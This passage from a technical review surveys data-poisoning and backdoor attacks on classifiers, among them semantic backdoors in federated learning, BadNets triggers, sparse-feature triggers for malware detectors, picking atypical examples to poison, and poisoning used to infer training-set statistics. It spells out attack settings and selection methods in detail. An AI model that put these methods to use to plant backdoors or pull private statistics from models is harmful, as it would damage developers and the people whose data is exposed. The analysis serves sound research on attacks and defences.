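Choosing a natural group can help an attacker as much as better optimisation. Jagielski and colleagues ran Witches' Brew, an existing attack on individual images, against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, using 500 poisoned examples each time. The attack changed the model's predictions for an average of 13.4% of the images when they came from one cluster, and 7.2% when they were random images from one class. In the best of 24 attempts, it changed 95.1% for the clustered images and 30.0% for the random ones. Similar inputs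 are easier to attack together, though the best attempt again did far better than the average.

### The green cars

Attacks on natural features predate FeatureMatch. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a CIFAR-10 model classify green cars as birds. They did the same for cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. They called these semantic backdoors because the feature that triggers the error is part of the scene, so nobody has to alter a picture.

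To test this attack, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained on 27 of the 30 suitable pictures of green cars in CIFAR-10 and measured success on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of the other three. Jagielski and colleagues, contrasting the attack with their own tests, say it was not evaluated on green cars outside the attacker's set. This is not quite right, since the three pictures were unseen, but three pictures are very weak evidence about green cars in general, even with many rotated versions of each.

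The more important difference is that the attacker could alter the model's parameters as well as its training data. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changed parameters, which a central server averages. The attacker in this experiment controlled one of 100 participants, trained a copy on the mislabelled cars, and multiplied the resulting change by 100 before sending it. Averaging reduced the change to its original size, so the attacker's model in effect replaced the shared one. The attack's success rate on the chosen feature immediately rose to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images, and then declined as honest participants continued to train.

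Poisoned data without the multiplication failed completely in the same one-round test. Over many rounds, a data-poisoning attacker needed to control 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. The green-car results show that a model can learn a false rule about a rare natural feature without getting worse at anything else, but they are weak evidence that an attacker with few participants can insert such a rule through poisoned data alone.

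Two details do support the argument about rarity. The experimenters gave pictures of green cars only to the attacker, and they report that the model forgets the false rule faster when other participants have similar pictures. They also tested false rules in a model that predicts the next word, where the attacker tried to make a certain sentence end in "delicious". The word before "delicious" was either "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the data, or "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times. The attacker had to change the model's parameters only half as much when the word was "tastes".

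*(A)iSpy* (2026), which describes trojans in machine-learning infrastructure, again uses the example of green cars being labelled as birds. The attacker names the group, and a detector trained to recognise its members picks them out. The attacker needs access to the developer's systems, which the attacker in the other experiments doesn't have, but no longer has to find and submit suitable examples. Vetting the people who contribute data would therefore not stop this attack.

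### Why groups of similar size differ

The damage figures show that some groups are much more vulnerable than others, but they don't explain why. Rose and colleagues tested many more groups with stronger attacks to find out, and found no significant correlation between a group's size and the amount of poison needed to corrupt it.

They generated 1,430 artificial datasets with two classes and two features, and varied both the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. In each dataset they formed 16 clusters and targeted the members with a negative label. From the Adult data they formed 4,338 groups by combining up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex, and targeted the people with lower incomes. They excluded groups that the clean model already mostly misclassified, since those need no attack. This left 12,317 artificial groups and 2,736 census groups.

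Rose and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the model got half the group wrong, because in earlier tests with the whole group, a few outliers often determined the result.

Their attacker constructs a target model that misclassifies the group, then computes poisoned examples that pull the training towards that model, instead of flipping labels. The number of poisoned examples required depends heavily on the target model. For one artificial group, it was 87 with a target model that fitted the rest of the data well, and 647 with one that also made unnecessary mistakes elsewhere. A group can therefore look resistant only because the attacker chose a poor target model, so the experimenters tried several for each group and kept the attack that needed the fewest poisoned examples. A better attack might still exist, so their figures are upper limits on the number needed.

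The first predictor of an attack's difficulty was how far apart the two classes were in the whole dataset. When the classes overlapped and the clean model was inaccurate, nearly every group was easy to corrupt. In one such dataset with 2,000 clean examples, the hardest of the four illustrated groups needed only 70 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the clean total. When the classes were far apart, attacks needed more poisoned examples on average, and the number varied widely between groups.

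In those well-separated datasets, a group's position mattered most. A slight tilt of the model's boundary line can put a group at the edge of its class on the wrong side while most other examples stay on the same side. To reach a group of the same size in the middle, the line also has to pass over many other examples, and training on each of them pushes it back. In one dataset, two groups had similar sizes and lay at roughly the same distance from the line, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but misclassifying one took twice as much poison as misclassifying the other.

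Of the four measures Rose and colleagues tested, only the loss difference captures this resistance from the surrounding examples. A developer can estimate it without carrying out an attack, by training a model to make errors on the group and measuring how much worse it fits the rest of the data. The study covers only linear models, so it is unclear whether the loss difference predicts difficulty equally well for large neural networks.

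### Confidence is a poor guide by itself

Jagielski and colleagues expected groups close to the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, to be easier to attack. The evidence is mixed. Among the measures Rose and colleagues tested, the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group both reflect how securely the model classifies it, but neither correlated strongly with the difficulty of the attack. Even a group near the boundary can be hard to corrupt if the model confidently classifies the examples around it.

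More recent work on single images suggests that the model's behaviour during training matters more than its final confidence. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes. They tried to make the model assign each image to each of the nine other classes, using slightly altered, correctly labelled images as 1% of the training set. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but few images were close to that average. Of the combinations of image and target class, 59% succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than four trials out of ten.

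To predict which images would resist the attack, researchers trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the planes with the highest scores and 94% for those with the lowest. Final confidence didn't reveal this difference. In a test with planes that the attacker wanted misclassified as birds, two sets of images both ended training with an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the images that the models had classified correctly almost throughout training and 91% of those they had classified correctly less consistently.

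The score predicts success best for images with very high or very low scores. In a random sample of 200 plane images, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for the same attack and −0.51 for another. The score also mattered more at low poisoning rates. For images of dogs, the attack succeeded on nearly all images regardless of score at a poisoning rate of 1%, while at 0.1% it succeeded on 26% of high-scoring images and 66% of low-scoring ones.

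The score failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, and some of the lowest-scoring images were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had too few examples per class to train in a regular way. If they are right, the score may also fail on rare groups, which have few examples by definition. The experiments also tested only attacks on single images by an attacker who knows the training data, so they apply to groups only by analogy.

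Even a rare group that the model can treat separately may therefore take a lot of poison to corrupt. If the model learns the right answer early and keeps to it, the amount of poison that works for most targets may not be enough. An attacker with a comparable dataset can find the weak groups by experiment, training a few models and trying the attack on them.

### When developers give small groups more weight

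A developer who tries to reduce errors in small groups may make the attack easier. Some training methods try to find such groups automatically and give them extra weight. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and repeats those examples many times when training a second model. The idea is that examples from small groups are hard to learn, so the first model will get most of them wrong.

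Poisoned examples are hard to learn too, because they contradict the clean ones. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which few of the water birds appear against a land background. They carried out a subpopulation attack in which poison made up 2% of the training set. Just Train Twice picked out 94.6% of the water birds on land, as intended, but also 98.2% of the poisoned images. It picked out only 4.8% of the images from the well-represented groups.

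Across several kinds of poisoning, the extra weight raised the attacker's success rate by 15 to 97 percentage points. It helps the attacker reach the flip threshold because the developer multiplies the poisoned examples but not the clean ones with the opposite label. Suppose a word appears in 90 emails, all of them legitimate, and an attacker adds five labeled "spam". Five are too few to change the first filter, which gets all five wrong. If the company then repeats each mistake 20 times, the second filter trains on 100 spam emails with the word and 90 legitimate ones.

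## How few examples teach a planted correlation

A trigger is a rare property that the attacker manufactures, such as a string of characters that no clean email contains. Its clean prevalence is zero, so the flip threshold is also zero. The ceiling on total harm no longer applies, because a spammer can add the string to every later message. The developer's test emails don't contain the string, so measured accuracy stays the same.

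An attacker may need more than one example even when the threshold is zero. The threshold compares label counts for identical inputs, but a trigger has to work on inputs that are not in the training data. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to a few pictures of the digit zero and leaves their labels correct. The training data still contains no sevens with that mark. If the network is shown one, the shape is evidence for "seven" and the mark is evidence for "zero", and label counts don't determine which one it predicts.

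### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines a trigger as any secret property that the attacker chooses, represented by a function that returns 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for all others. This is formally the same as the property *f*. In the paper's scenario, the victim pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test data that the attacker has not seen. The attacker must therefore preserve accuracy on clean inputs and change the answers only where the trigger appears.

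To explain why this is possible, Gu and colleagues imagine two networks side by side. One classifies street signs, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. The user fixes the design, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training on poisoned examples can find weights that do both jobs in one network. They point out that recognising inputs with a particular property and treating them differently is a normal use of a neural network.

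In street-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. After the researchers retrained a network for US signs to classify Swedish ones, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

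BadNets reveals little about how few poisoned examples an attacker needs, because its attacker runs the training and can use any number of them, change the learning rate or even set the network's parameters by hand.

### One to three examples among 60,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how the effect grows from a single example upwards. They were studying accidental correlations, but their procedure is the same as a clean-label trigger attack. They added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of a target class, such as the digit zero, and kept the labels.

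They used MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 images). They trained a plain network with two hidden layers on the digits and clothing, and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They repeated each measurement with five networks with different random starting points.

Three of the seven patterns were small marks of increasing strength. Another three were random noise patterns, fixed in advance, that covered the whole image with pixel values of up to 25%, 50% or 100% of full brightness. The last resembled the digit one, to test whether a network could learn to associate a feature of one class with another.

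To measure what a network had learned, Yang and colleagues defined a spurious score. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class *c* for image *x*, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \varepsilon$$

They set *ε* to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for all three datasets.

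With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of patterned images increased from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some cases a single image was enough. The networks also learned the pattern that resembled a one. On CIFAR-10, the network learned the pattern even though training shifted the images at random, which kept changing the pattern's position.

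The small counts depend heavily on the pattern. Across the seven patterns, the average score correlated closely with how much the pattern changed the image (0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). The figure of one to three images comes from full-strength noise over the entire picture, which anyone inspecting the training data would notice. With the strongest of the small marks, only the plain networks learned the correlation from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network needed slightly more, and the ResNets and VGG-16 failed to learn it.

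The number of parameters didn't explain these differences. A plain network with about 204,000 parameters was more susceptible than a convolutional one with 312,000, and VGG-16, with 134 million, was slightly less susceptible than ResNets with under two million. Jagielski and colleagues found more damage when they retrained more parameters of the same network, so a network's type may matter more than its size.

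### Raised scores and changed labels

A raised score is a much weaker result than a changed label. If the pattern increases the predicted probability that a seven is a zero from 1% to 15%, the image counts fully towards the score, even though the network still classifies it as a seven. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be too subtle to alter the predicted labels.

They also measured accuracy on test images with the pattern added, leaving out images that already belonged to the target class. This accuracy began to drop further at around 10 to 100 patterned training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. (The paper gives 0.001% to 0.01%, which does not match its own counts.) This measure still does not show how often the attacker would get the intended label, because it counts any wrong class as an error, and strong noise caused errors even in networks that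 had never seen it in training.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, even in networks trained with thousands of patterned images. Across all the networks, it ranged from 97.6% to 98.3% on MNIST, from 85.9% to 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 87.6% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

A small rise in probability can still reveal private information to someone who studies the network's outputs. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone photographed against pink, so an outsider could have inferred that the picture was in the training set.

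They tested this risk with membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. To learn how outputs differ between training images and new ones, they trained a shadow model, a stand-in for the target, on data they knew. When only a few training images had the pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on those images than on images overall, so the owner of a rare example is more exposed than the owner of an ordinary one.

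### Rules about autumn and dim light

Artificial noise is an extreme case, so Yang and colleagues also tested natural contexts with NICO++. Each photograph in the dataset is labelled with one of 60 kinds of object and one of six contexts, such as autumn, dim light or grass. In each trial they removed every training photograph with a particular context, then added some that all showed one kind of object, for instance aeroplanes in autumn. They then trained a ResNet and counted how many test photographs of other objects in autumn it classified as aeroplanes.

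Ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased the count in five of nine trials. With 100 photographs, the increase was significant in every trial that used dim light or grass. The count measures changed labels, which are stronger evidence than a raised score, but a significant increase can still involve only a small share of the test photographs.

The experimenters had removed all clean examples of each context from the training data before they added the ten photographs. In an ordinary dataset, bears and bicycles would also appear in autumn, and each such picture would contradict the rule. The experiment shows how few examples a network needs to learn a false rule about a natural context that appears nowhere else in its training data. An attacker creates the same situation with a trigger.

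### Why one example can matter

Yang and colleagues explain the sharp effect of the first few examples with a toy model. Each input has a genuine part, which distinguishes the positive class from the negative one with some noise, and a separate part that contains only noise unless the pattern is present. The labels are +1 and −1, and in training the pattern appears only in positive examples. The learner is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the labels by minimizing the squared error.

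Let *p* be the share of training examples with the pattern, *S* the squared length of the pattern, and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance of the noise in that part of the input. Let *G* and $\sigma_G^2$ be the corresponding quantities for the genuine part. For small *p*, solving their equations shows that the pattern raises the learner's output by about

$$\Delta \approx R \cdot \frac{pS}{pS + \sigma_S^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + G}$$

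(The paper's printed approximation has the pattern's length in place of *G*, which does not follow from its equations.)

A few examples can be enough because the fraction that contains *p* reaches one half when *p* equals $\sigma_S^2/S$, which is tiny if the pattern uses pixels that hardly vary in clean images. The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black. If it were always black, $\sigma_S^2$ would be zero, the fraction would equal 1 for any *p* above zero, and the first patterned examples would have the full effect in this idealised model. Yang and colleagues call the change a phase transition. When the pixels do vary, the effect grows smoothly from zero, though possibly very steeply.

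The factor *R* is the part of the label that the genuine features leave unexplained, and it limits how far correctly labelled examples can shift the output. If *R* is 0.2, the learner gives a typical negative example an output of −0.8, and the pattern can raise this only to −0.6, so the predicted label stays negative. If the attacker puts the pattern on negative examples and labels them positive, the pattern has to account for the whole distance from −0.8 to +1, and the predicted label changes. The same reasoning suggests that an attacker who can't change labels should choose examples that the genuine features explain poorly.

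Yang and colleagues do not claim that the calculation extends to neural networks. The formula depends only on the share of examples that contain the pattern, not on their number. Researchers have also examined this distinction in language models.

### What weakens the rule, and at what cost

The formula also suggests increasing $\sigma_S^2$ artificially as a remedy. Adding random noise to the training inputs does this directly, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect in the formula. Both reduce the influence of a pattern that few examples support, but they also weaken the genuine features somewhat. In the toy model, input noise lowered both clean accuracy and the effect of the pattern, while weight decay could improve accuracy under some conditions.

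In neural networks, both methods lowered the spurious score and raised patterned accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy when the experimenters set the strength well. A developer who doesn't know the pattern can't measure patterned accuracy, so would have more trouble choosing the right strength. Gradient clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the network, helped only at settings that also reduced clean accuracy. None of the three methods fully removed the correlation.

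Deleting the patterned images after training did not help either. Yang and colleagues took networks trained with 3 to 100 images containing the strongest noise, removed those images and continued training for as long as the original training had lasted. The scores stayed about the same. Correcting the networks with influence functions also failed. This is probably because the networks already fit the clean images well and none of those images contains the pattern, so training on them does not penalise a response to it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green-car rule, by contrast, did fade with further training.

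### Unused values in malware data

In malware detection, an attacker can find an existing property that almost no program has instead of inventing one. Detectors describe each program by hundreds or thousands of features, many of them counts that can range from zero into the tens of thousands. Most programs have low counts, so large parts of the range are almost empty.

Antivirus engines label the programs that attackers submit, so the attack has to be clean-label. The attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs and, once the detector has learned to associate the trigger with them, puts it into malware. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a success rate of more than 97% with 1% of the training data poisoned. The trigger used 8 of the 2,351 available features, chosen because they strongly influenced the model's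 decisions.

The attack in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) needed far less poison because it used feature values that few programs have. The attacker looks for features where almost all programs have similar values, divides the range of each into five segments and picks the rarest value in the segment with the fewest programs. For the number of zero-size sections in a Windows program, for example, the trigger value was 17. The attacker then puts the trigger into harmless programs that look unlike other harmless programs, so the detector cannot easily classify them by their ordinary features and has to rely on the trigger.

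The attack was tested on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs with 300,000 harmless and 300,000 malicious examples for training. After training with 30 poisoned programs, or 0.01% of the harmless class, the neural network detected only 0.013% of the malware it had previously classified correctly once a trigger of 16 features was added. Its accuracy on programs without the trigger stayed at about 99.3%. In a further test, a single poisoned program reduced detection to zero.

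Most of this effect came from how empty the chosen region was. When Tian and colleagues used the same kind of trigger but picked harmless programs by an older method, 30 programs were still enough to cut detection to 0.026%. With the same selection method but a trigger based on influential features, detection stayed above 40%.

These figures assume an attacker who knows the training data and the model and can set any feature directly. The attack on Windows programs still worked when the attacker had only separate data and could change only features that are easy to edit in real files. Under those limits, thirty poisoned programs reduced detection to 0.018%. Tian and colleagues built 200 real programs with the trigger, most of which still ran correctly in a test environment. But the attacker always had to know which features the detector used, and the attack transferred poorly to LightGBM,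 a detector made of decision trees, even with thousands of poisoned programs.

Android apps were harder to attack. Each feature only records whether an app contains a certain component, so it has just two possible values, and less of the feature space is empty. With ten poisoned apps, again about 0.01% of the harmless class, and a trigger of four features, the network still detected 53% of the marked malware. Reducing this to 0.5% took a trigger of 32 features.

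Tian and colleagues then removed the sparse regions, which directly tests their explanation. They replaced extreme values with less extreme ones and merged rare values with their neighbours until each remaining segment held at least 8% of the programs. Small numbers of poisoned programs no longer affected the Windows detector, and it still detected about 30% of the marked malware when more than 15% of the training examples were poisoned. The change reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it raised the share of harmless programs that the detector flagged from 0.48% to 0.74%. On the Android data, they could only drop rarely used features, and the improvement was modest.

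### Choosing which examples to poison

The malware attack uses atypical examples, which image researchers have also found to be more effective. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who supplies only the images of the target class and knows nothing about the other classes or the developer's model. The attacker uses a publicly available network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures each image's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours. The attacker adds the trigger to the most isolated images and leaves their labels correct.

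The table compares this choice with a random one. In each case the attacker poisoned 5% of the target class. That is 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, for CIFAR-10, and 0.19% of the training set for GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Each figure is the percentage of triggered test images that a ResNet assigned to the target class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, atypical images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, atypical images |
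|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 30.8 | 90.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Second image blended in | 28.9 | 47.7 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Faint wave pattern | 50.3 | 81.7 | 47.6 | 51.8 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing which images to poison almost tripled the patch's success rate. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, which agrees with the toy model, is that a network learns little from the trigger if it can already recognise the image from its ordinary features. For traffic signs, the choice helped much less, and the patch failed almost completely either way. Even with 20% of the target class poisoned, its success rate did not exceed 22%.

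The smallest test used 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, with Narcissus, an existing attack that optimises the trigger itself. Averaged over three attempts, the attack changed 56% of the labels when the poisoned images were chosen at random, 90% when they were atypical and only 13% when they were typical. A few dozen correctly labelled images can be enough to control most answers on CIFAR-10 if the attacker optimises the trigger and chooses the images well. Given the results for traffic signs, such small numbers may not be enough on every dataset. Of the attacks described here, only the one on Windows malware detection reliably changed labels with fewer than ten poisoned examples.

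Adding more poisoned examples can weaken an attack. Tian and colleagues increased the number of poisoned programs from 1 to 10,000 and found that extra programs tended to reduce the attack's success if they were typical of the harmless class. The detector could classify those programs without relying on the trigger, so it gave the trigger less weight. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a set of poisoned examples is.

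*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that attackers can also improve on random selection of the examples to poison when the inputs are texts. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) criticises earlier methods for selecting examples without regard to the trigger, although the selection and the trigger can make each other more effective.

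Developers sometimes seek out the same atypical examples. In active learning, a developer saves on labelling costs by repeatedly picking the examples that seem most informative and having only those labelled. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. When the developer picked the images the model was least certain about, the reported rate of poisoned selections rose from about 6% at the start to 81% after 15 rounds. With random picks, it stayed below 12%.

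## Using the inserted correlation to reveal training-set statistics

An attacker can also use the flip threshold to measure how common a property is in the training set, by adding a known amount of poison and checking whether the model learns the false rule. The model learns it if few clean examples have the property, but not if many do. Chase and colleagues built their property inference attack on this idea.

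### A game between two possible prevalences

Chase and colleagues describe the attack as a game. A challenger tosses a coin to choose between two prevalences of the property, *t*₀ and a higher value *t*₁, and draws clean training data with the chosen prevalence. The attacker knows both values but not which one was chosen. The attacker then supplies poisoned examples that make up a share *p* of the final set, and the challenger trains a model on all the data. The attacker sends inputs to the model, sees only the predicted labels, and wins by identifying the chosen prevalence. Guessing wins half the time, so an attack with 50% accuracy reveals nothing about the prevalence.

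In the pooled spam filter example, one company wants to know how much of its competitors' email is negative in tone. Suppose the final training set has 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 are poisoned, all negative and labelled "spam". Either 30% or 70% of the 9,000 clean emails are negative. Suppose also that one text makes up 1% of the negative emails, and that a third of its clean copies are spam.

| Share of clean emails that are negative | Clean copies labelled spam | Clean copies labelled legitimate | Poisoned copies | More common label |
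|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 18 | 10 | Spam, 19 to 18 |
| 70% | 21 | 42 | 10 | Legitimate, 42 to 31 |

A Bayes-optimal filter's response to this one email would reveal the right answer, but its response to some others would not. If all clean copies of a text were legitimate, the filter would label it legitimate in both cases, and if half were spam, it would label it spam in both.

The flip threshold determines which emails are informative. The poison changes the answer for an email when its signed certainty is below *p*/(*t*(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.1, this threshold is 0.1/(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.370 if 30% of the clean emails are negative, and 0.1/(0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.159 if 70% are. The attacker should therefore query negative emails with a signed certainty between 0.159 and 0.370, meaning that between 31.5% and 42.1% of their clean copies are spam. Without poison, both thresholds are zero, so an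 ideal classifier gives the same answers in both cases and no email is informative.

### Theorem 9

Real learners are not ideal, so Theorem 9 of Chase and colleagues allows for some error. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*(*n*), a model trained on *n* examples has an error rate within *ε*(*n*) of the Bayes error. This must hold for clean data and for every mixture of clean and poisoned data that the attack could produce. Suppose that for some margin *τ* between 0 and 1

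$$\Pr_{x}\left[\frac{p + 2\tau t_1}{t_1(1-p)} < \mathrm{crt}(x) \le \frac{p - 2\tau t_0}{t_0(1-p)} \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = 1\right] > \frac{2\,\varepsilon(n)}{\tau}$$

where crt(*x*) is the signed certainty of *x*. Then an attacker exists who wins the game with probability at least 1 − 2*δ*(*n*).

Enough inputs must have the property and lie well inside the window of informative certainties. The margin *τ* moves each end of the window inwards by 2*τ*/(1 − *p*). For the inputs that remain, one label is clearly more common in the poisoned data, so each wrong answer adds noticeably to the learner's error. A learner that got half of them wrong would exceed the error the theorem allows. The attacker can therefore query a random sample of these inputs and infer *t*₀ if most of the answers are "spam" or *t*₁ if most are "legitimate".

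The condition is strict. In the example with 30% and 70%, the two ends of the window meet when *τ* reaches 0.048, so the informative inputs must make up a fraction greater than 42*ε* of all inputs. If only 30% of inputs have the property, *ε* has to be below 0.7 percentage points even if all of them are informative. Models trained on a thousand examples are unlikely to come that close to the Bayes error. The theorem explains how poison creates the leak, but the evidence that ordinary models leak this way comes from experiments.

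### How the attacker chooses queries and reads the answers

An attacker cannot look up the signed certainty of an email, so in the practical version of the attack, the attacker estimates it by training many models on samples of similar data, half of it with the property and half without. If 40% of these models label an email "spam", the attacker estimates its probability of being spam as 0.4. The attacker then uses two sets of emails as queries: the poisoned emails and those whose estimated certainty lies between −0.4 and 0.4, a wider range than the theorem suggests.

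Chase and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is rough. If 40% of the clean copies of an email are spam, a good model will label it "legitimate", and so will nearly all the others in the collection. Disagreement between models measures how easily a prediction changes with the training sample, which is only indirectly related to the mix of labels.

The attacker compensates by learning which queries are informative. The attacker assembles many datasets with prevalence *t*₀ and as many with *t*₁, adds the same poison to each, and trains a shadow model on each. The attacker then sends all the queries to every shadow model and trains a simple linear model to predict from the answers which prevalence a shadow model was trained with. The linear model gives little weight to uninformative queries. To infer the prevalence in the real model's training set, the attacker sends the real model the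 same queries and feeds its answers to the linear model.

The poison consists of examples with the property and the label that is less common among them. (When the property is common in both cases, the attacker poisons its absence instead.)

### Census records and Enron emails

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on a census dataset of 299,285 people, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and on 33,717 emails from the company Enron, where it detects spam. They used small training sets, generally 1,000 records for the census and 2,000 emails for Enron. The attacker had to distinguish between these prevalences:

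| Dataset | Property | Lower prevalence | Higher prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Female | 40% | 60% |
| Census | Black | 10% | 25% |
| Census | Random yes-or-no value | 5% | 15% |
| Enron | Negative sentiment | 5% | 10% |
| Enron | Random yes-or-no value | 30% | 70% |

Without poison, attack accuracy was low for all five properties. With about 10% poison, it rose to about 90% or higher for each, and on the census data 4% to 5% was enough. Negative sentiment was the hardest property to infer because it had to be computed from the words and its two prevalences were the closest together.

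The experimenters compared their method with a 2018 attack by Ganju and colleagues, which uses no poisoned data but can read all the model's weights. The figures are attack accuracies on the census data.

| Property | Reads the weights, no poison | Sees labels only, no poison | Sees labels only, 3% or 5% poison | Sees labels only, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poison) | 100% |
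| Black | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poison) | 98% |
| Random value | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poison) | 100% |

For sex and race, the weights already revealed the prevalence, and poisoning substituted for access to them. The random value was unrelated to income or anything else in the records, so it didn't help an unpoisoned model make predictions, and even an attacker who could read that model's weights did no better than chance. Poisoning made the value useful for prediction by correlating it with the label. A developer therefore can't assume that a statistic is safe because it is irrelevant to the task.

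The attack also needed less computation. With 10% poison, it used 50 shadow models, whereas the earlier method used 1,000. In the test for sex, it took 161 seconds instead of 1,533.

However, the attacker in these experiments had a lot of data. Chase and colleagues set aside about a third of each dataset for the shadow models. For the census dataset, that is roughly 100,000 records, about a hundred times as many as the target model was trained on. Few attackers would have that much more data about a population than the developer does.

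Precision fell slowly as the poison increased, and was below 50% on the census data. Chase and colleagues attribute the low precision to the labels, since only about 10% of the people earned more than $50,000. An attacker could limit the further loss of precision on the census data by stopping at 5% poison. Chase and colleagues also point out that they judged detectability only by the model's behaviour, and that someone who read the training data might notice the poison.

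### Why better learners leak more

With 1,000 census records and 600 shadow models, attack accuracy fell steadily from 100% for a network with one hidden layer to 81% for one with five. Deep networks trained on so little data generalise poorly, so they follow the label frequencies less closely. This differs from privacy leaks caused by memorisation of training data, which are common and which larger networks tend to make worse because they memorise more. With 10,000 records and 1,000 shadow models, accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92%. The experiment changed both numbers at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the larger training set. In a separate test on training sets of 100 to 1,500 records, larger sets made the attack more accurate.

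*Distribution inference risks* (2022), which studies attacks without poison, seems to contradict this, because larger training sets gave more protection in its simulations. But the simulations separate different causes of leakage. A better fit reduces leakage that comes from limited data or from using the wrong kind of model for the data. It increases leakage when the two possible populations differ in how labels depend on inputs, because the model then reproduces that difference more accurately.

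Poisoning creates this last kind of difference. Before the attack, a given email is equally likely to be spam in both cases. Afterwards, how likely it is to be labeled "spam" depends on the prevalence of the property, and a good learner learns this dependence. Collecting more data therefore doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

### When the attacker adds too much poison

Accuracy against negative sentiment peaked and then declined as the poisoning rate rose towards 20%. Chase and colleagues suspected that every property has such a peak. When they tried higher rates with the random value in the Enron data, accuracy began to drop at around 30%.

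Theorem 9 predicts a decline because both ends of the window move upwards as *p* grows. A signed certainty cannot exceed 1, so once the lower end reaches 1 the window is empty, and the poison changes the answer for every email with the property at either prevalence. This happens when

$$p = \frac{t_1}{1 + t_1}$$

or 41% for a higher prevalence of 70%, and only 9% for a higher prevalence of 10%, as with negative sentiment. The attack on the random value began to weaken well before 41%, probably in part because the attacker kept querying mostly uncertain emails. In theory, all emails with a certainty below 0.4 change their label at both prevalences once *p* exceeds 22%.

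The attacker thus has to match the amount of poison to the prevalences in question, because a rule that always holds or never holds would reveal nothing about them. A wide margin would help a spammer, who only wants the rule to hold.

### Using confidence scores

Many models report a confidence score with each label, and these scores can shift long before the label changes. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack that uses these scores. The attack works with the logit of a confidence score *y*, log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above.

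The attacker collects examples that have the property and its majority label, relabels them with the minority label, and adds them to the training data. This raises the model's confidence in the minority label for similar inputs, and raises it more when the property is rare. The attacker then trains up to four shadow models for each of the two candidate prevalences, sends them up to 1,000 queries, fits a Gaussian to the logits for each prevalence, and sets a threshold between the two Gaussians. If most of the real model's logits lie above the threshold, the attacker concludes that the prevalence is *t*₀.

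The attacker needs only a few shadow models because it treats the answers to all the queries as samples from one distribution. Each shadow model therefore supplies hundreds of data points for estimating the distribution's mean and spread, whereas in Chase and colleagues' method it supplies only one training example for the linear model.

### Checking the formula for the shift

The size of the shift follows from counting labels, as in Claim 12. Let *r* be the probability that a clean copy of input *x* has the majority label, and *π* the share of all clean examples with the property that have this label. The attacker copies only examples with the majority label, so *x* is *r*/(*πt*) times as common in the poison as in the clean data. In the poisoned set, copies of *x* with the minority and majority labels occur in the ratio

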